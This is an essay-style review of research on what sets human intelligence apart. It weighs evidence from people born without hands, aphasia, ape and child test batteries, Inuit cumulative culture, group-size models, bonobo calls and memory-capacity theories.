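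National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass* describes a related experiment, which tested whether an observer can see how an effect comes about and then produce it in a new way. Babies could do this, but crows could not, even though they make tools. Taylor still thinks it is too early to conclude that crows cannot reason about hidden causes, because small changes in a task often greatly change an animal's results. For example, crows that ignored weight when dropping objects can judge how heavy something is by watching it move in the wind.

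### People born without hands

If children needed to handle objects to develop human reasoning, those born without hands should reason poorly. *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy* (Kopp and Shaperman, 1973) describes a boy born without arms or legs. He explored the world by looking, listening, and batting and rolling things with his head and trunk until he received an artificial arm at two and a half. When the researchers tested him at about three, he was at or near the normal level for his age on most measures. *Congenital Anomalies of the Limbs* (1964), which assessed 41 patients in Montreal with a range of limb differences, found no relation between intelligence and disability.

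Adults born without hands also understand what other people do with theirs. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested eight people whom they describe as born without upper limbs, although four had at least some fingers. Seven had gone on to higher education. The eight recognised mimed actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, as well as 27 people with typical limbs did. When the display reduced the actor to a few moving dots, the eight had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions.

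In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) mention one study that also found poorer short-term memory for hand postures. They suggest that watching other people's hands may largely make up for not having used one's own. These studies are good evidence against a large effect on reasoning, but they could miss a slight one because the groups are small and some of the people in them had partial hands or artificial limbs.

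Hands may still have been important in human evolution, because people born without hands inherit their brains from ancestors who had them. If hands made larger brains worthwhile for those ancestors, the genes that natural selection favoured will still build a large brain in a child without hands. Such a child also grows up among people who use their hands to prepare food, make tools and write books. AI systems without bodies likewise learn from what such people have written. A species in which nobody had hands would have no such help. The package view can therefore be true even if some people lack an ingredient, provided that they can learn from and rely on others who have it.

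## How much do language and social learning explain?

Many defenders of the package view explain human intelligence mainly by language and social learning, because even a child born without hands can learn from people who use theirs, as long as the child understands them and wants to learn. Some think language is a tool of thought, so an animal without words cannot reason as people do. Others think it mainly passes on knowledge, so each generation can start from what earlier ones found out. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, thinks people first evolved social skills and a desire to share goals and attention, cooperate and teach, and that language grew out of these.

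These claims make different predictions. If people think in language, an adult who loses it should also lose much of their ability to reason. If people use language only to share knowledge, the adult should reason as well as before but have trouble learning anything new from other people. If social skills came first, young children should be ahead of apes on social tasks before they are ahead on anything else.

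### Thinking without language

Severe aphasia is the loss of almost all language through brain damage. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of adults with this condition who have lost both vocabulary and grammar. Some can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically, plan, find their way around and work out what another person believes. Even one such patient is enough to show that the reasoning they can still do doesn't require language. Other patients lose language and some reasoning together, but this is weaker evidence that reasoning depends on language, because the language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking and one injury can damage both.

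Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to something similar but meaningless, such as a list of made-up words. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active in both understanding and producing sentences. But they show almost no response when people do mathematics, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. Mathematics and code instead activate the multiple-demand network, and thinking about beliefs activates a third network.

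Language can also be close to typical when reasoning is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes some degree of intellectual disability.

Fedorenko and her co-authors also argue that languages have the features we would expect of a code for communication. Sentences are easier to say and understand when grammatically linked words are close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words total 13, counting neighbours as 1. Japanese-style word order, which puts verbs last and replaces "to monkeys" with "monkeys to", gives 15. Orders that mix the English and Japanese patterns give 20 or 22, and few languages use them. Short links might help a private thinker too, so ambiguity is better evidence that language is suited to communication. Listeners can usually tell from context which meaning of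 a word the speaker intends, so a language can reuse short words. There is no obvious reason for a language of thought to be ambiguous, since people seem to know what they mean.

The linguist Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts rather than expressing them. This is hard to reconcile with the patients with aphasia who still reason logically. A defender could say that aphasia cuts them off from words but spares some deeper language system. The defender would then have to explain how anyone could detect that system in patients who have lost both vocabulary and grammar.

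A more modest claim is that children need words to build abilities that adults can later use without them. Some evidence for this is that young children do better on some reasoning tasks when an adult labels the relevant feature, for example by calling a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby". The best test comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language, some of whom go years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, but that they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. We would expect such delays if language is a major source of information, but they could also mean that words help reasoning develop. This evidence therefore rules out only the claim that complex thought is impossible without language.

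Accounts of "feral" children are much weaker evidence. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that humans who grew up among animals were not obviously better at solving problems than the animals, which would mean that most of human intelligence comes from upbringing. But stories of children raised by wolves are poorly documented, and nobody knows how the children would have developed otherwise. One commenter on the essay points out that people who severely neglect a child often justify it by claiming that the child never spoke. This may be an excuse, but if it is sometimes true, the disability came before the isolation. Some researchers estimated that Genie had a mental age of between five and eight when she was fourteen, but the abuse she suffered could explain that as well as her lack of language could. Deaf children who lack language are a far better comparison because many have caring families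 and otherwise ordinary lives.

So adults, at least, can reason without language. This removes one argument for the package view and fits the single-capacity view, which Piantadosi defends elsewhere. But a mathematician who loses language keeps the mathematics that other people taught her, so evidence from these patients doesn't show how much of human ability originally came through language.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

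Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans' cognitive advantage over other apes begins with social skills. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries (average age ten) and 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre (average age six). Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six concerned other individuals. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

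| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Telling which amount is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Combining amounts | 64 | 69 | 61 |
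| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding a reward from the shape it causes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling a useful tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a person's hint to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
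| Pointing to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Gesturing where a person will see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Working out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The researchers argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both. They take the results as support for what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. These skills appear early, and children use them to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack. If the hypothesis is right, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

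Each average depends heavily on a single task. The children did badly with the stick, which they had only one chance to use. Without that task, they would lead the chimpanzees on the physical tasks by about 73% to 67%. Without the copying task, which had only three trials, their social lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. The social lead would still be larger than the physical one, but the difference between them would be much smaller.

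Guessing may also have hidden a difference on the physical tasks. Participants could succeed by chance on nine of those ten tasks, but on only a third of the social ones. On a task with two options, someone who knows nothing still scores 50% on average, so differences in knowledge can only show up in the top half of the scale.

A later study, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), raises more doubt about the physical tasks. The 18 macaques and baboons tested had results largely comparable to those of the apes, even though great apes clearly outperform monkeys in Deaner's laboratory rankings. If these tests can't reliably separate an ape from a baboon, they might also miss a general difference between a chimpanzee and a child. Other teams have since given all or part of the battery to many more species, including lemurs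 and parrots, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

The most common objection is that the social tests favoured children, because a human always gave the hints, looked around and demonstrated the solutions. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species. The apes had also grown up in close contact with people, and they were bolder than the children around new people and objects. This answers the worry that the apes were nervous, but they may still have had less practice, since adults point things out to toddlers all day long. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. The researchers attribute this to dogs having been selected to live with people, but it could equally be that living in a human household makes these tests easier.

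The experiment also can't show that social skills came before language, because the children had already been talking for about a year. A social specialisation isn't the only explanation for the pattern, either. The children beat the chimpanzees on the three causal tasks that didn't require handling a tool, and the researchers concede that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. Such an ability would be much closer to a general capacity. They suspect that it evolved for understanding people and later spread to the physical world, but their results don't test that idea.

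The results count against a simple version of the single-capacity view, in which humans are equally far ahead on everything from early childhood. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect the human lead to grow with the amount of information a task involves. Most of these tasks involve very little, so the results are less of a problem for their view.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

By adulthood, people are far ahead of chimpanzees on physical problems too. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that culture explains much of this lead. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where the average winter temperature is about −30 °C. The Inuit of the region made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than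 the thread. They had no wood to burn, so they made lamps from soft stone, with moss for a wick and seal fat for fuel. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, probe the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, and wait, sometimes for hours, until a scrap of down over the opening moved.

Boyd and his co-authors doubt that anyone could work out alone how to survive in the Arctic. Anthropologists call such knowledge cumulative culture, meaning that people pass it on and improve it over generations until no individual could have invented it. In 1846 ice trapped the British explorer John Franklin's two ships at King William Island. The crews had a large library and three years of food, but they all died when the food ran short, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main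 harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his whole party survived.

Robert Burke and William Wills died in a similar way in Australia in 1861. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* describes how they ate nardoo, a plant that the local Yandruwandha people ate regularly. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha removed the enzyme by preparing the plant carefully, but Burke and Wills ate it raw and developed beriberi, a vitamin B1 deficiency that hastened their deaths from malnutrition. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

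These cases aren't controlled experiments. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and the crews of two ships had to find food where the Inuit lived only in small groups. Burke and Wills were already badly undernourished. The comparison is more convincing because Amundsen and King, who were also outsiders, survived in the same places once local people helped them.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom by burying the dead with their possessions. This left the group without kayaks, bows or fish spears. Caribou and fish were plentiful, and the survivors remembered the tools and were as intelligent as their grandparents, but in forty years of need they couldn't work out how to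 make them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

Boyd and colleagues direct this argument mainly at Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker, who explain human success by people's ability to improvise solutions. Boyd's group accepts that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. Their evidence shows that people need more than individual intelligence to live in the Arctic, but intelligence still matters. A chimpanzee in Amundsen's place would not have learned to build a sled even if taught, and social learning may itself depend on a general capacity.

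### Do larger groups know more?

If people's abilities depend on what their group knows, they should also depend on the group's size. Some researchers use the term "collective brain" for a group that invents and remembers more than any one member could. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* says that such a group's inventiveness depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they copy one another and how varied their ideas are, but that each of these can also harm innovation.

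In 2004 Henrich proposed a mathematical model of the effect of group size. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or invention. In a group of N learners, the expected change in the best person's skill from one generation to the next is:

change = β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the teacher, β is how much the copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. A harder skill has a larger α. To keep the skill from declining, a group needs about 83 learners when α is five times β and about 616 when α is seven times β. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools and other technologies after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

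In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) tested a related idea with jigsaw puzzles. They put 80 students into ten chains of four generations each. Every student had 12 minutes to do as much as possible of a 100-piece puzzle, starting from scratch and without a picture of the finished puzzle. In five chains, each generation was one student, who could see the previous student's partly finished puzzle. In the other five, each generation was three students, who worked separately and could see all three puzzles from the generation before. The number of pieces joined rose over the generations in the groups of three, but not in the chains of single students.

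A jigsaw is an easy case for the theory because it has one right answer, and a piece that one person places correctly is useful to everyone else. Kempe and Mesoudi contrast it with an earlier experiment on paper aeroplanes, in which people who watched two or three builders did no better than people who watched one. Combining parts of two good aeroplanes may produce one that doesn't fly. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* makes the more general point that what people seem to need for cumulative culture depends partly on the task researchers chose.

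Researchers can also disagree about what an experiment found. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that a team led by Maxime Derex had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They could design simple arrowheads or more complex fishing nets. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved their arrowheads and kept up the quality of their nets. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answers that the reanalysis wrongly treats group members as acting independently, and estimates that a person playing alone would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end.

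That estimate shows how a group can keep a skill without making anyone better at it. If each player has a 20% chance of making nets, the chance that at least one player in a group of N makes them is 1 − 0.8^N, or 36% for a group of 2, 59% for 4, 83% for 8 and 97% for 16. Members of larger groups were also slightly more likely to make nets, but Derex reports that the difference could be due to chance. So the game is good evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but little evidence that they make their members more capable.

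It's harder to show that population size mattered in real history. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that Henrich's model assumes everyone learns from the best person available. People in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where they do, population size has no effect on skill. They add that people who lose their best teachers don't have to give up a difficult skill, because they can spend more time practising or rely on other food.

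Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, on ten Pacific islands and in two samples of 45 and 40 food-producing societies. But two studies, of 20 and 34 hunter-gatherer populations, found no such link. The hunter-gatherer results matter most for human origins, because all humans lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago. The Polar Inuit case doesn't depend on Henrich's model, however, because a group can lose a skill when the people who have it die before teaching anyone else.

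### Calls and traditions in other animals

Linguists have long regarded compositionality, the ability to combine meaningful parts into larger meanings, as a hallmark of human language. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) distinguishes a trivial form from a non-trivial one. "Blond dancer" is trivial because it describes someone who is blond and dances. "Bad dancer" is non-trivial because the meaning of "bad" depends on the word it goes with, so a bad dancer need not be a bad person.

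Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both forms of compositionality in wild bonobos. They adapted a method linguists use to estimate what words mean from the contexts in which they occur. IFLScience's *Scientists listened to bonobo calls and found remarkable similarities with human language* reports that the bonobos combined calls in four ways, three of them non-trivial. For example, they make a soft peep before a whistle in tense social situations. Townsend told reporters that the team "would never say that bonobos have language", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There might be something human in the way bonobos communicate*.

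The main doubt is whether two calls in a row are really a combination. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses the Japanese great tit, which gives an alert call before a call that summons others. Birds that hear the pair gather to harass a predator. They might do so because the pair has a meaning of its own, or because an alert and a summons from the same bird are enough to suggest danger nearby. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* gives some evidence of a real combination in another bird, the southern pied babbler. Babblers often ignore alert calls and approach slowly when they hear only a summons, but they approach faster when they hear both. Yet a person who heard "Watch out!" and then "Come here!" might also hurry more than someone who heard only "Come here!", even though these are separate sentences.

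It's also unclear how unusual the bonobos are. Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* quotes a sceptic who would be more impressed if the same method failed to find the pattern in bacteria. Berthet agrees that nobody yet knows whether other animals would produce similar results.

Apes learn something about how to use their calls. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls* reports that chimpanzees learn the meaning of their "raspberry" sound rather than inherit it. *Utterance evolution* describes how young chimpanzees use single calls and start to combine them as they grow up. Kanzi, the captive bonobo who learned to flake stone, could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", so he understood that word order matters.

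But Kanzi struggled with phrases inside other phrases. In "the dog that chased the cat ran away", a listener has to connect "ran away" with the dog, although "the cat" is closer. People can keep nesting phrases this way, which lets them describe situations that nobody has described before. *Primate Communication May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human* (Cockerill, 2026) reports growing evidence that other primates may use nested patterns too. A nested pattern of sounds would be an important discovery, but still much less than a sentence unless the nesting also changed what the sounds meant.

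Other animals also have traditions, and some of the conditions for cumulative culture may be fairly common. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons reproduced patterns on a touchscreen, each animal's answers became the patterns for the next, and the patterns grew more structured along the chain. The baboons weren't trying to improve the patterns, so repeated copying can create order without any special intelligence. But the experimenters set up the chain, and wild baboons would have to watch one another closely enough to keep it going.

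Boyd and his co-authors wrote in 2011 that there was no convincing case of animals using social learning to build up skills that an individual could not learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 weakened part of that claim. Bumblebees learned from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that they had failed to open alone, and chimpanzees learned from trained companions to work a food dispenser that none of them had mastered in three months. But in both cases people had to train the first animal, and the skill did not improve as it spread. The Inuit, by contrast, improved the kayak over many generations without an outside trainer.

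## Was the human difference one change or several?

Improving a kayak takes skilled hands, good teachers and a lot of memory, so we can't tell from the kayak which of these sets humans apart. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a single inherited change was enough to set humans apart, an increase in how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts. Much of their evidence comes from tasks that have nothing to do with speech, tools or other people.

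### Learning and memory in people and other animals

In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects on a board and gets food by tipping over the odd one out. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Monkeys and chimpanzees eventually learned the rule, but children needed far less practice. The table shows this result and others that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected.

| Task | People | Other animals |
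|---|---|---|
| Choosing the odd object: trials to reach 90% correct | 203 (ages 3 to 5), 96 (age 6) | 2,208 (chimpanzees), 3,508 (monkeys) |
| Telling sequences apart: trials to reach 90% correct | 30 | 400 (macaques) |
| Remembering pictures | over 2,500 in five hours | 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years (baboons), 1,000 in 700 sessions (pigeons) |
| Repeating a sequence of locations: longest reliably above chance | 6 | 4 (baboons) |
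| Recalling where six numerals flashed on a screen | 80% correct | 65% correct (chimpanzees) |

The younger children learned the odd-object rule in about an eleventh of the trials chimpanzees needed, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi's own figures, although they say it was a fifth. Children are unlikely to have evolved a special skill for wooden blocks, so Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the difference to faster learning in general. Language may have helped too, since three-year-olds have often heard adults say "same" and "different", and labels help young children with other reasoning tasks.

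The picture results are harder to compare. Researchers estimate that people can remember more than 200,000 pictures, about 50 times as many as baboons. But the baboons had to learn which of two responses went with each picture, while the people only had to recognise pictures they had seen. The baboons' task was harder, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Animals have particular trouble remembering the order of stimuli. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) combined 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or even with green followed by green, and some still made these mistakes after thousands of trials. People approached 100% accuracy in about ten trials. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* reports that bonobos failed in much the same way, while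 five people averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

The sequence hypothesis is narrower than Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory. It holds that humans evolved a better memory for order in particular. Reindl and colleagues (2025) challenge it in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*. They found that people and chimpanzees both did better when a sequence made causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that the same results support it.

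A better memory for order would also be one change, and it might explain a lot, since speech and tool-making both depend on doing things in the right order. But it would not explain why people learn the odd-object rule faster or remember more pictures, because order doesn't matter in either task. Those two results are better evidence for a general increase than the sequence results.

### How a little more memory could matter

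Cantlon and Piantadosi also have to explain how a modest increase in memory could make something as new as grammar possible. They use a computer model of a learner that looks for the shortest rule that generates what it has seen. Given the sequence abbabbabb, the learner can store all nine letters, or it can store a rule:

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

The inner "pair" makes bb, the outer "pair" puts an a in front to make abb, and "repeat" writes that out three times. If each operation, letter and number counts as one item, the rule has seven items (repeat, pair, a, pair, b, b and 3), two fewer than the sequence itself. The rule is also more useful than a memorised list, because a learner who has it can guess what comes next.

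A learner with room for only the first six letters, abbabb, would save nothing by finding the rule, which would still have seven items, with a 2 in place of the 3. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared sequences with the shortest rules that could produce them. Their model had more operations than the two used here, including reversal and alternation, so it could describe some patterns more briefly. Even so, a learner that could hold fewer than four or five items would find almost no patterns.

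The exact threshold depends on which operations the learner starts with, and it is unclear whether apes fall below it. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five numerals about as well as people, and by some estimates people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. So the model shows that a small increase in memory can have a large effect, but not that such an increase separates people from chimpanzees.

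Cantlon and Piantadosi find further support in computer science. A computer with less than about log(log n) memory for an input of n symbols can recognise only simple patterns, called regular languages. It can check that a sequence repeats ab, but not that a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's, which requires counting. With more memory, it can recognise other kinds of patterns.

However, the theorem concerns memory that grows with the length of the input. A brain's memory has a fixed limit, so like any device with fixed memory, it can recognise only regular languages if inputs can be any length. People reach the limit of their memory quickly, and few can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", in which the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator and the senator laughed.

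Child development provides more direct support. Between the ages of three and five, children learn that another person can believe something false. In one study, their ability to combine several relations in other kinds of problem accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in understanding false beliefs. But many things improve between three and five, including vocabulary, so the result does not show that a greater capacity to combine relations caused the improvement.

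### Did the apes have the same chance?

Children and apes differ in upbringing as well as in species. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins examined nine studies that reported a human advantage in understanding others. In all nine, the apes took the tests in cages and the children did not. In eight, the age ranges of the apes and children didn't overlap. One study compared one-year-old infants with apes averaging 19 years old. Another averaged the scores of apes from institutions with those of two apes that had grown up among people, though these two understood pointing about as well as the children did.

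This criticism concerns social tests, but upbringing also affects simple learning. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. They did worse at reversal learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although both groups had lived in the same facility for the previous six years. Cantlon and Piantadosi use reversal learning as evidence of differences between species.

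Unequal practice can also make a chimpanzee look better than humans at a task. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) describe a highly trained young chimpanzee that beat university students at a spatial memory test. When other researchers gave students equivalent training, the students did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

The fairest comparison would give an ape and a child the same upbringing. In one project that came close, the bonobo Kanzi and a girl both grew up from infancy with people who spoke to them and used a keyboard of symbols. The researchers tested them over nine months, when the girl was about two and Kanzi was about eight. The girl's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while Kanzi's stayed at 1.15. One child and one bonobo prove little, but Laland and Seed also conclude that apes raised by humans do better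 than other apes but still fall clearly short of people. Differences in upbringing probably make the human lead look larger than it is, but they don't explain all of it.

Laland and Seed see little evidence that humans are vastly better at domain-general thinking. They point out that working memory has similar features in people and other animals, such as how it handles interference and its use of active rehearsal. Cantlon and Piantadosi can accept that similarity, because they claim that people have more of the same kind of memory.

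A bigger problem for them is that nobody has measured information capacity directly across species. They write that evolution doubled this capacity in humans, but the human lead over chimpanzees is elevenfold on the odd-object task and close to nothing on the task with five numerals. One capacity could produce such different leads if some tasks depend on it more than others. To test that, researchers would need to measure capacity on some tasks and predict the size of the lead on others.

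### A break in reasoning about relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, also think that one difference explains a great deal, but they consider it a difference in kind. They argue that only humans can compare relations by the roles things play rather than by how those things look. Even preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs. Penn and colleagues think this ability helps explain human language, culture, logic and reasoning about hidden causes, and that neither language nor culture alone can account for it.

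Some animals seem to be counterexamples. In a standard test, an animal sees two identical objects, AA, and must choose BB over CD. If it sees a mismatched pair, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without comparing relations, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the sample.

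An experiment with two baboons and two people supports their explanation. Both species learned the test with displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 bits when all the icons match and log₂ n bits when all n differ. Sixteen different icons therefore have 4 bits of entropy, but two have only 1 bit, much closer to the 0 bits of matching icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the baboons did as well as before on matching icons but fell to chance on different ones. The people were hardly affected. This is what we would expect if the baboons were judging variety and the people were using a rule about sameness.

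Later successes do not settle the matter. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite crows that matched pairs by shape, colour or size, but a crow could also do this by comparing how varied the items in each pair are. They also report that chimpanzees do better on such problems after learning a token that stands for "same" or "different". If the difficulty is holding four things in mind at once, a token would help by replacing two of them with one. But a chimpanzee might also match one token to another without comparing the relations they stand for. A better test would use pairs such as bird and nest, where the two relations don't look alike, and vary how much the animal has to remember.

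Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies (2008)* attributes the apparent gap between humans and chimpanzees to extinction. If other human species had survived, the abilities that now separate the two might seem to vary gradually across species. The paper calls it premature to conclude that a single trait explains all the differences.

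### Abilities that strengthen one another

Laland and Seed think that several ordinary abilities became extraordinary by strengthening one another. For example, until about age eight or nine, children who have to make a tool on their own do no better than other flexible tool users. One such task is making a hook from a piece of wire, which a crow has also done. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching other people. Understanding what others intend also helps children learn words, which adults can then use to teach them about tools.

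This resembles the mutualism theory of test scores, except that the feedback also runs through cultural history and evolution. It is plausible partly because different abilities use many of the same brain regions. Laland and Seed cite an analysis of 1,469 brain-imaging studies in which a typical region was active in tasks from nine domains. Improving such a region could help with many tasks at once.

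Cantlon and Piantadosi object to theories of several adaptations because a theorist can always add another one. Laland and Seed's version is less open to this objection because it implies that giving an animal one human-like ability should improve others, as happened with the symbol-trained chimpanzees. But Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect the same result, because a symbol saves memory. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to test whether animals with more capacity do better on all kinds of tasks without aids such as symbols.

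### Exploration, exploitation and care

The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She argues, according to an announcement of one of her lectures (Santa Fe Institute, 2025), that people have several kinds of intelligence, which suit different stages of life. Children explore, adults exploit what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. The motives and abilities that suit one stage conflict with those that suit another, so nobody can be at their best in all three at once.

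In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik compares childhood to a "high-temperature" search, which tries many unlikely options instead of improving the best one found so far. A creature that had to feed itself could not risk failing so often, but human children have adults to protect them. She adds that species with longer childhoods tend to have more intelligent and flexible adults.

Teaching involves one such conflict, because it gives children a quick answer but makes them explore less. In experiments, when an adult who seemed knowledgeable showed children one function of a new toy, they were less likely to discover its other functions.

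Two ways of using a mind can conflict and still rely on the same capacity. The same memory could help a child explore and a grandparent teach, just as a person uses the same legs to sprint and to take long walks but can't do both at once. Gopnik's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that one number could rank minds for every purpose. It also adds a long, protected childhood to the package.

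### Who has which ingredients?

If human ability depends on a combination of traits, other species should lack at least one of them. The table compares six kinds of animal. Vocal learning means learning to make new sounds by copying them. Laland and Seed list elephants, whales and dolphins, and songbirds (which include crows) among the animals that do it, and find little evidence of it in non-human primates.

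| Animal | Large brain | Hands or a substitute | Vocal learning | Rich social learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Hands | Yes | Yes, with teaching and language |
| Chimpanzees | Fairly large, about a third of ours | Hands | Very little | Some, including local tool traditions |
| Elephants | Yes, three times ours by weight | Trunk | Yes | Probably, within families |
| Dolphins | Yes, some heavier than ours | Only a beak and flippers | Yes | Yes |
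| Crows | No, but dense in neurons | Beak and feet | Yes | Some |
| Octopuses | No, though large for an invertebrate | Eight arms with suckers | No | Little, since most live alone |

Only humans clearly have the full set of traits, as the package view implies, but this is weak evidence because people chose the traits knowing which species had succeeded. Humans are also the only animals in the table with chins, so a column for chins would fit just as well. Species that have some of the traits but did not succeed are better evidence. Elephants have heavy brains and octopuses have nimble limbs, so neither trait is enough on its own.

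Elephants are also the most difficult case for the package view, because they come close to having everything on the list. A defender can reply that an elephant has far fewer neurons in its cortex than a person, or that copying sounds falls far short of language. Both points are true, but each makes the conditions stricter after the fact. The defender needs to state the conditions in advance and test them on species that weren't used to choose them.

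One success proves that the human combination was enough in at least one set of circumstances. It cannot show that every ingredient was necessary, because there is no other success to compare it with. It is also weak evidence about how improbable the combination was, because the first species to build cities would be alone at first whether another followed a million years later or never. Even if Neanderthals had survived and built cities, they would hardly count as an independent case. Laland and Seed cite an argument that sophisticated language goes back at least 500,000 years, to an ancestor Neanderthals shared with us.

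### How far the views can be reconciled

The main change may have been in a general capacity, while the package of specialties explains why that change was worthwhile. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow for this by separating how human minds became different from why they did. For an ancestor with good hands and skilled companions, extra memory could bring in enough food to supply the energy it used, and the growing stock of knowledge would make the next increase in memory more valuable.

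Laland and Seed accept much of this. They think the easiest way for primates to evolve better cognition is to grow the whole brain for longer and put existing circuits to new uses. They also think social learning helped our ancestors feed large brains by giving them access to rich foods that were hard to obtain. On this account, a broad increase in capacity and a package of traits that reinforce one another are parts of the same history.

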